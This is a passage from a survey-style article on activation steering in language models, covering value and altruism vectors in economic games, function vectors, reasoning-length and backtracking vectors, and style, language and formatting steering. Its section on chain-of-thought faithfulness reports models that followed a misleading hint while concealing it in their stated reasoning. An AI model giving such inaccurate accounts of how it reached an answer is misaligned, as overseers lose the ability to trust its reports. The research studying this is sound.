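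The match with the circle is partial, and the published p-values make it look more certain than it is. They are consistent with a test that treats all 190 pairs as independent, although each vector appears in 19 of them. The pattern held for new samples, paraphrased texts and a set of examples that mostly had a single value label. It was stronger in larger models. It was weaker in instruction-tuned models, which are the ones most people use, and the correlation for contrastive activation addition fell to 0.24 in those models.

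Abootorabi and colleagues then steered towards each value and tested the other 19. Methods that matched the circle tended to favour compatible values over opposing ones, while BiPO and the other optimised methods shifted these values less predictably. These effects are relative, because the calculation subtracts each vector's average effect and each target's average gain. Suppose a vector for achievement raises the power score by 12 points and the universalism score by 4, and the average gain is 8. If all values are equally easy to raise, universalism counts as −4 even though its score rose.

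These results still measure only stated endorsement. In about 97% of the examples, the answer that fits the value came from a human-written argument and the other answer came from a language model, so a vector could gain some points on every value by favouring human-sounding text. Subtracting the averages should remove most of this effect from the comparisons between values, but not from the gains on the target. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that moral vectors built from short, curated stories may not transfer to other languages or moral systems, and that steering may change refusal or bias even when accuracy looks stable.

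### Giving money away

*Persona Vectors in Games* compares what a model says with what it does in the same experiment. The researchers built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5 7B, a 2024 model, from its answers to 50 moral dilemmas under altruistic and selfish instructions. They then had the model play six economic games. In the Dictator Game, it receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. The other player can't respond, so the model had no strategic reason to be generous. The model gave an average of $15 without steering and $55 with a steering coefficient of 3.

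Steering against altruism was less reliable. It made the model slightly more selfish down to a coefficient of −2, but with stronger negative steering the model offered more again in two games. The researchers suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. Another possible explanation is that strong steering damaged the model's output, since coherence scores fell and the model's reasons sometimes stopped matching its decisions.

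The clearest mismatch between what the model said and what it did came with a forgiveness vector. In a Trust Game, the model can send money to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. In this version, the partner had already kept everything once. As steering towards forgiveness increased, a judge rated the model's answers as more forgiving, but the model sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence in careful steps and sent around $30. A researcher who read only the text would have called the steering a success. Caution after a betrayal may be compatible with forgiveness, but it isn't the behaviour the vector was meant to produce.

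Choices in the Trust Game also depend on both values and beliefs, because someone may send more money out of kindness or because they expect more back. The researchers built separate vectors for expecting altruism and forgiveness from others. These changed the model's predictions about the other player more than the original vectors did, so the model seems to encode its own generosity partly separately from other people's.

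*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a vector from the Dictator Game and applies it to other games. In the Trust Game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted. Contributions to a shared pool moved the same way. The vector hardly affected answers to three numerical reasoning puzzles, which makes it less likely that the vector just made the model produce larger numbers.

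The study also varied how much each gift was worth to the recipient, from a quarter of its cost to four times as much. Giving rose with steering, and the size of the gifts could show which value the vector represents. With $100 and gifts worth four times their cost, a player who wants equal shares gives $20, while one who wants the largest total gives everything. When gifts are worth only a quarter of their cost, the player who wants equal shares gives $80 and the other gives nothing. A vector for a general habit of giving would raise gifts in both cases without following either pattern.

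Risk preferences can be measured in a similar way. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) steers SAE features for risk in a lottery game and records the switching point, the prize at which the model takes the gamble half the time. The researchers could aim for a chosen switching point by adjusting the steering strength, whereas small changes in a prompt's wording made the switching point jump by large and unpredictable amounts. The switching point reflects how the model trades risk against reward, which is what economists usually mean by a preference.

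There is less evidence that goals can be steered. Wehner and colleagues cite work by Mini and others, who used steering to change which goal a maze-solving network pursued. The goal was visible in the network's movements, so a change in wording could not explain the result, but the network was not a language model.

### Separating a changed value from changed talk

None of these experiments establishes that steering changed a value in the full sense. The altruism results come closest, because one vector changed the sacrifices the model made in several games. But the games are similar and all obviously about sharing. A model that was playing a generous character, or treating the game as a test of generosity, could make the same choices and then ignore other people's interests in a task where they aren't mentioned.

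A stronger test would build the vector from one kind of material and look for its effect in agent tasks that never mention the value. Return to the model that books travel. Let E be the emissions that a train saves compared with a flight, in kilograms, and P its extra price in dollars. Across many bookings, one could fit

log odds of choosing the train = b + wE − mP

The weight w measures how much emissions count, m measures how much money counts, and b measures any general preference for trains. If b = 0, w = 0.02 and m = 0.05 before steering, the model will choose a train that costs up to $40 more if it saves 100 kilograms of emissions, and up to $8 more if it saves 20.

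If steering doubles w, these limits become $80 and $16. If it instead raises b by 2, they become $80 and $48, and the model will pay $40 extra even for a train that saves nothing. Both changes give the same limit for a saving of 100 kilograms, so telling them apart requires bookings with different savings. If steering has changed the model's value, w should rise relative to m, and a similar change should appear when the model chooses a supplier or plans a building.

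The model should make these choices without explaining them, so that green-sounding text can't influence the score. The experiment would also need two comparison vectors: a random one of the same length, and one built from texts that discuss the environment without expressing concern for it. If the second changed the bookings as much as the vector being tested, the topic alone would be enough to explain the change.

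## Can tasks and ways of reasoning be steered?

A vector that steers a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, has to make the model work out a new answer for each input. Researchers have done this for short, familiar tasks with vectors taken from the model's activations as it processes examples. They can change the style and length of longer reasoning fairly easily, but have had less success making it honest.

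### Function vectors

People often give a model examples of a task instead of describing it. Given "hot: cold, big: small, early:", a model will usually continue with "late", although the prompt never mentions opposites. This is called in-context learning. A prompt with examples is called few-shot, and one without them is called zero-shot.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a way to carry the rule over from few-shot prompts to zero-shot ones. They first averaged the residual stream at the last token of many antonym prompts and added this average to zero-shot prompts in GPT-J, a model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J then gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a better vector, they looked for the attention heads that carry the rule:

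1. Collect few-shot prompts that the model answers correctly. Record what each head adds to the residual stream at the last token, and average this over the prompts for each task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small". The examples no longer show a rule, and the model often fails.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with that head's average from step 1. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
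4. Repeat this for every head, average the effects over all tasks and prompts, and keep the heads with the largest effects.
5. Add up the average outputs of those heads for the task of interest.

The effect of a head h in step 3 is

effect(h) = P(right answer, with h replaced) − P(right answer, with h unchanged)

If the probability of "late" is 0.10 on a shuffled prompt and 0.25 after the replacement, the effect is 0.15. The sum in step 5 is the function vector:

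v = Σ ā(h), over the selected heads

where ā(h) is the average output of head h for the task. Todd and colleagues used 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, and the same 10 for every task. Only the average outputs differ between tasks.

They then added the function vector to the last token of a zero-shot prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. Over six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, while adding the simple average of the residual stream raised it only to 9.5%. Llama 2 70B's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8% with function vectors. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J scored 46.1% with function vectors and Llama 2 70B scored 74.2%. These figures count only inputs that the model gets right when it sees ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out.

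In GPT-J, the vectors' scores varied widely by task: 83.2% for capital cities, 70.5% for capitalising a word, 48.2% for antonyms, 47.0% for plurals, 44.7% for translation into French and 19.7% for the past tense. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", it raised the share of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%, even though the correct completion is a synonym.

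Todd and colleagues tested whether these vectors work only by favouring certain words. When they converted the vector for capital cities directly into word scores, the top words were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They therefore built substitute vectors that favour the same 100 words as the originals. The substitute for capital cities still scored 58.1%, so vocabulary may explain much of that vector's success. The substitute for antonyms scored only 4.8%, about a tenth of the original's accuracy, so the antonym vector must do more than favour certain words.

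### Function vectors against in-context vectors

Liu and others proposed the in-context vector, a method that uses pairs of whole examples, such as a toxic sentence and a polite version of it, and doesn't require finding particular heads. The researcher runs both examples in a pair through the model, takes the difference between their activations, and combines these differences over several pairs. The researcher then adds the resulting vector at every layer and token position, with an adjustable strength.

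Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, tested both methods on small Llama 2 models from 2023. Four tasks had exact answers: antonyms, synonyms, capital cities and capitalising a word. Two "behavioural" tasks asked for a broad shift, from toxic to harmless text or from a negative review to a positive one. Function vectors won on all four exact tasks, and in-context vectors won on both behavioural ones. These are some of the scores:

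| Task | No steering | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalising a word | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Making toxic text harmless | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Making a negative review positive | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |

When in-context vectors got their two highest scores, the model's text became much less fluent. For the reviews, a measure of how varied the text is fell from 3.52 to 2.37 because the model repeated itself. Brumley and colleagues also left out the most repetitive answers when they calculated accuracy. In one published example, the steered model was supposed to detoxify an insult but wrote "A:" repeatedly. When the examples were formatted differently, the text was much more fluent and in-context vectors still beat function vectors on both tasks, but the steering effect was smaller.

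The format of the examples also mattered for exact tasks. When Brumley and colleagues built the capitalisation vector from examples in Liu and others' original style, it scored 25.9%, slightly below no steering. It reached 66.5% when the positive half of each pair was a question with the right answer and the negative half was the same question with random words. They also searched for the best strength and number of examples for in-context vectors but not for function vectors. Because this tuning favoured in-context vectors, it strengthens the evidence that function vectors work better on exact tasks and weakens the evidence that in-context vectors work better on behavioural tasks.

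Function vectors did well on tasks such as naming capital cities, where the 20 most important attention heads had a large combined effect, and badly on tasks such as detoxification, where that effect was small. This is probably because a few heads can carry a precise rule, while politeness depends on many parts of the model. Performance also depended on where researchers added the vectors. Adding them at two middle layers improved results on the behavioural tasks by up to 21%, but every such change worsened results on the exact tasks.

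### Bringing out an ability or adding one

A function vector for capital cities consists of a few thousand numbers, and the same vector works for both France and Japan. It is too small to hold a list of capitals, so the facts must come from the model, and the vector only selects which of the model's abilities to use.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested steering on 12 tasks in six models from 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. He used the difference in mean activations between few-shot and zero-shot prompts instead of a sum of head outputs. Accuracy was 82% to 98% for the past tense and 85% to 100% for plurals, but only 3% to 39% for spelling a word backwards, which is hard for models of this size. How well a task can be steered also depends on the model. Naming the category a word belongs to ("dog", "animal") worked 90% of the time in one Gemma model but 9% of the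 time in a Llama model.

The higher a model's accuracy on a task without steering, the higher its accuracy tended to be with steering, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has. This is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steered score includes questions the model would have answered correctly without steering. Nadaf's zero-shot prompts also named the task, as in "What is the antonym of hot?", while those of Todd and colleagues contained only the input word. This may be why the past tense was the hardest of their six tasks in GPT-J but among the easiest in Nadaf's study.

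Some vectors seem to add an ability at first sight. Todd and colleagues wanted GPT-J to read a list of countries and name the capital of the last one. They built the vector by arithmetic:

last capital = last item + capital of first item − first item

The vector made by arithmetic got GPT-J to name the capital of the last item in a list correctly 60% of the time, compared with 32% for a prompt with ten examples. GPT-J could already find the last item in a list and recall capitals, so the vector probably combined these two abilities better than the examples did. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where it was right 6% of the time, compared with 45% for the prompt.

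Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a single vector acts like one example, blended from the examples used to build it, which would explain why it can't teach a complicated rule. One example such as "hot: cold" is enough to point to a rule that the model has already learned. But if the rule is a code that assigns an arbitrary number to each letter, one example reveals one number and leaves the other 25 unknown. Their theory predicts that single vectors will fail on high-rank mappings, which are roughly those with many independent parts, and they confirmed this in real language models.

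To show that steering had added an ability, a researcher would need to find a task that the model fails even with good instructions and plenty of examples, but succeeds at when steered with a vector. None of these experiments includes such a task. A vector trained by output optimisation might add a little ability, since training can put new information into it, but a few thousand numbers can't hold much.

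### Reasoning step by step without a prompt

Models often answer hard questions better if they write out the intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. People usually use a prompt to get a model to do this, but *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Language Models* (2024) uses a difference-in-means vector instead. The vector is built from about 300 questions from tests of logic, knowledge and arithmetic, each followed by an instruction either to think step by step or to answer immediately. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) builds a vector from a similar contrast, with "Let's think step by step" on the positive side.

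Wehner and colleagues report that such vectors can make a model reason step by step without being asked to. This is useful for studying how models start to reason, but less useful in practice, since the user could type the instruction. The steps the model writes may also be wrong, so a test of reasoning has to score the answers as well as check for steps.

### Backtracking and doubt in reasoning models

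Most work from 2025 and 2026 is on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. These models often stop to check themselves, with words like "Wait" or "Hmm". *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) steers three such habits (backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing an idea on an example) in two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. On 50 new problems, adding the vector for a habit made that habit more common in both models, and subtracting the vector made it less common.

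A backtracking vector could work just by making the word "Wait" more likely. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tested this by checking which words the vectors directly make more likely. Vectors from late layers directly raised the probability of backtracking words, but they steered less well. The most effective vectors did not have this direct effect, so they must work through later computation in the model.

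Those effective vectors came from a base model, the version that had not yet been trained to reason. They made the reasoning model backtrack but not the base model. The base model therefore already had the direction, but only later training connected it to backtracking.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tries a more elaborate way to get reasoning out of a base model. The base model writes the text, while a classifier based on the reasoning model chooses the next kind of reasoning step at each point and switches on a vector for it. If this hybrid performs as well as the reasoning model, then training mainly taught the reasoning model when to use steps that the base model could already perform. However, the vectors and their strengths come from training on the reasoning model's next words, which weakens this inference because some of the hybrid's ability could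 have come from that training.

Confidence seems to be separate from backtracking, though the two interact. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines the points where a model proposes an answer. A backtracking word follows at least half of the proposals made midway through the reasoning, but only about 2% of final ones. The researchers built one vector for confidence and another for commitment, the difference between midway and final proposals. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.028, yet the confidence vector could also change the probability of a backtracking word. The test covers only the next word, so it doesn't show whether the model goes on to correct anything.

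### Shorter chains of thought

Reasoning models often write far more than a problem needs, which makes them slower and more expensive to run. To shorten their reasoning, researchers contrast wordy steps with concise ones. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) describes a common version, in which steps that reflect or change direction count as wordy and steps that carry out a calculation count as concise.

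Azizi and Baghaei Potraghloo (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, built a steering vector from only 50 pairs of wordy and concise solutions. The vector shortened the reasoning by up to 67% on two sets of maths problems, and they report that accuracy did not fall in models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. On the harder set, an 8-billion-parameter model finished 2.7 times faster on average.

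*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reported a less favourable result, in which stronger negative steering steadily shortened the reasoning but also lowered performance. The two vectors probably remove different things. Azizi and Baghaei Potraghloo contrasted long English explanations with compact mathematical notation, so their vector could save words without skipping calculations. A vector that reduces the amount of reasoning will eventually remove steps the model needs. The difficulty of the problems also matters, since a model can skip most of its checking on easy ones without performing worse.

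A fixed push toward brevity is the same for easy and hard problems. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) describes ReBalance, a method that adjusts the steering during reasoning to avoid both too much thinking and too little. Budget forcing is a simple alternative that needs no steering vector. As *VERS* (2026) explains, it controls length by cutting the reasoning off early or by appending "Wait" to prolong it.

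### Making stated reasoning more faithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ley, Tanneru and colleagues, 2024) tried and failed to make Llama 3 8B Instruct's chains of thought more faithful by steering its activations.

They measured faithfulness by giving the model only the first part of its own reasoning and asking for the answer. They plotted the probability of the final answer against the share of the reasoning shown, and used the area above the curve as the score. The area is 0 if the probability is 1 from the start, before any reasoning is shown. If the probability stays at 0 until the last step, the area is close to 1, and the answer seems to depend on the reasoning.

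Ley, Tanneru and colleagues tried to make chains of thought more faithful with a method that closely followed inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues had used to make answers more truthful. They trained a probe on every attention head to separate chains of thought with above-median faithfulness from the rest. They then pushed the 2, 4 or 8 best heads along the directions given by their probes' weights, at three strengths. Without steering, faithfulness was 0.627 on algebra problems and 0.232 on TruthfulQA. No setting improved it significantly, and any gains tended to come with lower accuracy. The best heads and strengths also differed between datasets, which suggests that the probes' weights did not capture one general direction for faithfulness.

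This failure doesn't rule out other methods. Li and colleagues had got better results from a difference in means than from probe weights, and had steered 48 heads. Faithfulness, as measured here, is also hard to raise by steering. GPT-4 answered 90% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly but scored only 0.04 for faithfulness, because it hardly needed its reasoning to find the answer. To raise that score, a vector would have to make the model depend on steps it doesn't need. Prompting and fine-tuning didn't solve the problem either. Ley and colleagues found that faithful examples in the prompt helped somewhat but often reduced accuracy, and that the effects of fine-tuning varied between models and datasets.

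Newer work has had more success with a different measure. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, put a misleading hint into multiple-choice questions, such as a Stanford professor's support for a wrong answer, and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. In Gemma 3 12B, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the professor from 62% to 89% on MMLU questions. The model chose the suggested answer about as often as before, so the increase didn't come just from following the hint more often. Among the answers that matched the hint, the share that concealed it fell from 31% to 5%.

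The improvement was much smaller on two other sets of questions, at 10 and 6 percentage points. Steering had almost no effect on Gemma 3 4B, and little on Qwen 3.5 9B outside one dataset. Nguyen and colleagues found that where steering worked, the choice of examples hardly mattered, and a vector built for one kind of hint also worked for others. Only the largest model responded reliably, which may be due to its size, but three models are too few to tell. A model can mention a hint without having used it, so these results show that steering can make a model mention hints more often, which is only one part of faithful reasoning.

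### Why do tasks fail more often?

Tasks have the highest share of reported failures in the survey by Wehner and colleagues, at 4 out of 15. Stricter scoring may be part of the reason. Brumley and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its first word matched the expected one, so if the expected synonym of "big" is "large", "huge" counts as an error. Scoring for politeness is looser, because a judge can accept many different sentences as polite.

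Tasks also need an ability as well as an inclination. Almost any chat model can write a ruder sentence, but no vector will help much if the model can't spell backwards. The shape of the intervention may matter too. Wehner and colleagues describe toy experiments by Krasheninnikov and Krueger in which more flexible operations than addition could control more complex tasks, although simple ones did better with little data. Finally, the category is a mixture. It covers reasoning as well as word-level rules, and a failure to make reasoning more faithful says little about antonyms. (It may also overlap with style, since an instruction to format an answer in a certain way is a rule too.)

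Fifteen papers are too few to establish that tasks are harder to steer. If they were a random sample, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 52%. If the survey's 14 failures had been spread at random among all 121 reports, four or more would have been about tasks roughly 7% of the time. Even this overstates the evidence, because tasks were singled out only after all seven types were compared, and one type was bound to have the highest failure rate. Experiments on individual tasks are more informative. The same kind of vector can score near 100% on forming plurals and near 0% on reversing words, so the average for tasks depends mostly on which ones researchers choose.

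## Can style, language and grammar be steered?

Style, language and grammar concern how a model words an answer, so a fair test has to check that the wording changed as intended and that the content stayed the same. If a vector is supposed to make a model explain photosynthesis in French, the text should be in French and still explain photosynthesis. Most experiments check the wording much more carefully than the content.

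Some of these concepts are defined less precisely than others, so readers may disagree about whether a paragraph sounds joyful but will agree about whether it contains a comma.

### Sentiment and writing style

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, built steering vectors from ordinary collections of labelled texts, with no need for matched pairs. The vector for a style s is

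v(s) = average activation over texts in style s − average activation over texts in all the other styles

For six emotions, this method needs six vectors, while a separate vector for every change from one emotion to another would require 30. Konen and colleagues used positive and negative Yelp restaurant reviews for sentiment, labelled Reddit comments for emotion, and lines of Shakespeare with their modern translations for writing style. They added the vectors at three middle layers of Alpaca 7B, a model from 2023.

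They also tried output optimisation, training a vector for each sentence and then averaging the vectors. This took about 150 hours for the Yelp reviews and about 150 for Shakespeare. Recording activations took at most 8 hours per collection and gave stronger steering.

They scored sentiment with VADER, a rule-based program, and emotions with a trained classifier. On 49 subjective prompts, such as a request to describe an artwork, the vectors shifted both sentiment and emotion. Steering worked better towards positive sentiment than towards negative. The vectors had almost no effect on 50 factual prompts, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, because a one-line fact leaves little room for tone. Asking Alpaca to write in a positive or negative manner barely changed the sentiment scores, though similar requests for emotions worked much better.

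The evidence for Shakespearean style is weaker because it consists only of example answers, without scores. In one example, the steered model defined happiness as a state "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow". This took a coefficient of 1.6, compared with 0.8 in the example for modern style. Konen and colleagues suggest that modern style needs weaker steering because the model already writes that way.

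In some examples, steering the style also changed the content. Konen and colleagues asked a model for an anecdote about a vacation. It described a relaxing family trip to the beach when steered towards positive sentiment, and racist abuse and a physical attack when steered towards negative sentiment.

The Yelp vectors also biased the model towards food. When it was steered towards positive sentiment and asked about a typical family's day in 1980, the model described breakfast, lunch and dinner. Subtraction should have removed food as a topic, because both sets of texts were restaurant reviews. Perhaps happy customers write more about the meal and unhappy ones more about the service, in which case subtraction would leave food in the vector.

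### What human readers notice

A classifier's score is only useful if readers perceive the same change. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, checked this with 190 people, who gave more than 7,000 ratings. They steered a variant of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions at eight strengths, and participants rated each text from 0 to 7 for every emotion and for how easy it was to understand. Because they added the vectors at every layer, even small coefficients had large effects. These are the average ratings for the intended emotion:

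| Emotion | No steering | Coefficient of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Readers noticed five of the six emotions, but steering towards surprise had no effect. The surprise vector came from 5,839 comments and the fear vector from only 814, so a shortage of data can't explain this. Readers also agreed less about which texts were surprising. The average of ten raters had a reliability of 0.28 for surprise, compared with 0.71 or more for the other emotions. Surprise may depend less on tone than on whether something unexpected happens, which would make it partly a matter of content.

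Human and classifier ratings usually rose together, but they differed for anger. As steering towards anger increased, the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score went above 0.5. Human readers saw the anger, along with some disgust and sadness. Researchers relying on this classifier alone would have concluded that anger is hard to steer.

Texts stayed clear up to a coefficient of about 0.15. The strongest effects in the table came at higher coefficients, where the texts became harder to understand, most of all for disgust and surprise.

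### Switching the output language

Language is easier to score than tone, because a program can identify it reliably. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, switched the language of Gemma 2 9B's output by changing a single SAE feature at a single layer. They ran 1,000 English sentences and their translations through the model and looked for the features whose average activation differed most between the two languages. As the translations share the meaning of the originals, the difference should mostly reflect language. They then raised the chosen feature by that difference, which amounts to

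h ← h + Δd

where d is the feature's direction and Δ is the average difference in its activation.

They tested this on 500 English prompts. One program identified the language of each output, and another, LaBSE, compared the output's meaning with the prompt's. Outputs in the wrong language got a similarity of 0. As a prompting baseline, they gave the instruction-tuned version of the model the same prompts with a request such as "Please generate in French".

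| Language | Right language, steering | Right language, prompting | Similarity, steering | Similarity, prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% | 0.509 | 0.277 |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% | 0.458 | 0.595 |
| French | 85.2% | 62.6% | 0.395 | 0.477 |

Steering produced the right language more often than prompting in all four cases. But the prompting scores look low for a model that can write these languages, and clearer prompts would probably have scored higher. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) found that the same instruction-tuned model and three others usually answered in the requested language when prompted to, which left little room for steering to improve the results.

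It is harder to tell how often the meaning survived. The similarity scores depend on language as well as meaning, because every output in the wrong language scores 0. If the prompting baseline was scored the same way, we can divide each average by the share of outputs in the right language to get the average similarity among those outputs. This is 0.46 to 0.52 with steering and 0.74 to 0.78 with prompting. By this measure, outputs in the right language stayed closer to the prompt's meaning, on average, with prompting than with steering.

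This still doesn't prove that steering lost the meaning, because LaBSE compared the output with the prompt, not with a correct answer. A model that only translated the prompt would get an excellent score. Chou and colleagues argue that steering preserved meaning, and cite as evidence that two unsteered English outputs for the same prompt had a similarity of only 0.456. But that figure measures the similarity between two outputs, so it isn't a suitable benchmark for the similarity between a prompt and an output. A better test would be to ask bilingual readers whether the French text answers the question as well as the English text does.

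The choice of layer matters a lot when steering language. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, steering preserved Spanish and French meaning best at layers 29 to 36 and had little effect in early layers. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) describes vectors for language and for topic that worked at only 20% to 40% of the layers on average, even under a generous definition of success that only required a sentence to contain the target word and avoid stuttering.

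Researchers have since tried to make language steering less damaging. Adding a vector at every token makes the model worse at predicting text in languages the steering isn't meant to affect. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes adding the vector only at tokens where the two main features of the language to be replaced are active. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) trains SAEs on multilingual text for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and reports steadier steering and better text than publicly available SAEs produce.

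Chou and colleagues tested four languages, all widely used online. Stolfo and colleagues tested 19, including much less common ones, without asking for the language in the prompt. For each language, they looked for a layer where steering improved accuracy on validation prompts. They found one for 7 languages in Mistral 7B and 17 in Gemma 2 9B. Steering worked in all four models for German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Bulgarian and Finnish, but in none for Gujarati and Punjabi. A vector can't make up for a model's weak command of a language, just as a task vector can't make a model able to spell backwards.

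Their language vectors also encoded some subject matter. When Stolfo and colleagues converted the Urdu vector directly into word scores, the top words included "Islam" and "Pakistan", and the Hindi vector gave "India" a high score. Steering with such a vector might change a model's language and also make it write more about the region where people speak that language.

### Formats that need no planning, and formats that do

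Stolfo and colleagues were mainly interested in formatting instructions, such as writing in lowercase or using bullet points. For each instruction, they ran the same requests through the model with and without it and took the difference in means at the last token. They scaled the result to length one, giving a vector u, and chose the coefficient separately for every activation h:

c = z̄ − h · u

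Here z̄ is the average value along u for requests that include the instruction. If z̄ is 10, an activation at 4 gets a push of 6, and one at 11 gets a push of −1. Both end up at 10, so this rule can't overshoot along u the way a fixed coefficient can.

They tested the vectors on IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, using four small models from 2023 and 2024. Without any instruction in the prompt, the models complied about 10% of the time by accident, for example by writing a sentence with no commas. Steering raised this to about 30%. Written instructions alone worked better, with 60% to 90% compliance, and adding steering to them gave a notable further gain in two of the four models.

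The average hides large differences between instructions. For each one, Stolfo and colleagues searched for a layer where steering improved accuracy without making the text too repetitive, and left the model unsteered if they found none. The table gives the number of models, out of four, in which they found such a layer:

| Instruction | Models, no instruction in the prompt | Models, instruction in the prompt |
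|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | 4 | 3 |
| All capitals | 4 | 4 |
| No commas | 4 | 3 |
| Highlighted passages | 4 | 3 |
| Set number of bullet points | 4 | 3 |
| Quotation marks around the answer | 3 | 3 |
| JSON, a structured data format | 1 | 3 |
| Title in double angle brackets | 1 | 0 |
| Several labelled sections | 0 | 3 |
| Prescribed closing sentence | 0 | 3 |
| One of three prescribed answers | 0 | 0 |

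The search used only about eight examples per instruction, so single entries could easily be wrong. Overall, a constant push seems to suit rules about capitals or commas, which a model can follow by making the same small choice at every token. It suits JSON and titles less well, because JSON requires the model to keep track of which brackets are open, and a title requires it to open the brackets, write something and close them again. Some vectors for titles and prescribed answers pushed so hard towards the relevant symbols that the model wrote only a string of them, such as "<<<".

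When IFEval asks a model to end with a prescribed sentence, the sentence differs in every prompt, so a single vector averaged over many prompts can encode the instruction but not the sentence itself. Steering helped three models follow this instruction when the prompt contained the sentence, and none when it didn't.

Counting seems to be a similar problem. One vector used for every request for an exact number of bullet points can't specify the number, such as six. It can make bullet points more likely, which will sometimes produce the right number by luck. A requirement of "at least three" highlighted passages is easier to meet, since a model that highlights more than three still passes.

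Steering can shorten a model's output. Stolfo and colleagues built a vector from requests to be brief and added it with increasing strength while Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, wrote the plot of a film. The plot fell from 324 words without steering to 228 at a coefficient of 5, 203 at 10, 81 at 20 and 23 at 40. With a coefficient of 20, the model also stayed within limits of one to five sentences more often when the prompt stated the limit. They used the same vector and coefficient for all five limits, so the vector made the text shorter in general, and the number had to come from the prompt. They also report positive results for exact lengths.

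Stolfo and colleagues found that a vector for the instruction "do not use the word step" raised the probability of "step", presumably because mentioning a word activates it even when the sentence contains "not". They instead built a vector for including the word and subtracted it, and the model then used the forbidden word much less often.

A program that checks formatting can also miss serious damage to an answer's content. The IFEval check for sections doesn't test whether the sections contain anything. In one case, the steered model wrote in capitals as intended but repeated the same few sentences. In another, it listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the 13 original American colonies. Stolfo and colleagues found few such cases, and steering reduced answer quality on average by about as much as a written instruction did.

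### Why researchers like to test steering on grammar

Grammar can provide an even cleaner test. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to be "are" because "keys" is plural, although the nearer noun is singular. A researcher can build thousands of sentence pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and then compare the probabilities of "is" and "are". This test needs no judge, and a longer or more dramatic answer can't raise the score. Because the outcome is a single word, it is also easier to predict from a vector's word scores whether the vector will work.

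*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao, 2023) examines BERT, an older model that fills in missing words instead of writing text from left to right. Hao found that BERT encodes the subject's number linearly, and that altering this encoding had predictable effects on how accurately the model conjugated verbs. Earlier studies had found weaker effects, which suggested that linear encodings influence a model's behaviour without determining it. Hao concludes that the linear encoding does determine verb conjugation in BERT.

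She also found that the encoding starts at the subject's position and has moved to the verb's position by the final layer. If the sentence contains other clues to the subject's number, such as a second verb that agrees with it, the encoding also spreads to other positions in the middle layers. An intervention therefore has to target the right word at the right layer. Changing the activations at the subject's position in the final layer would be too late, because the information has already moved.

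*CausalGym* (2024) uses many such linguistic tasks to compare methods for finding directions that affect a model's behaviour. Distributed alignment search did especially well. It trains a direction so that swapping the part of the activation along it between two sentences changes the model's next word accordingly. A trained method may learn to force an output without finding the model's own encoding of grammar, so the benchmark adds control tasks to make the comparison fairer.

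A high score on such a test shows that a researcher can change one word in an otherwise fixed sentence. The model doesn't write the rest of the sentence, so the test can't show whether the model's own writing would still make sense.

### Tense and aspect over a whole sentence

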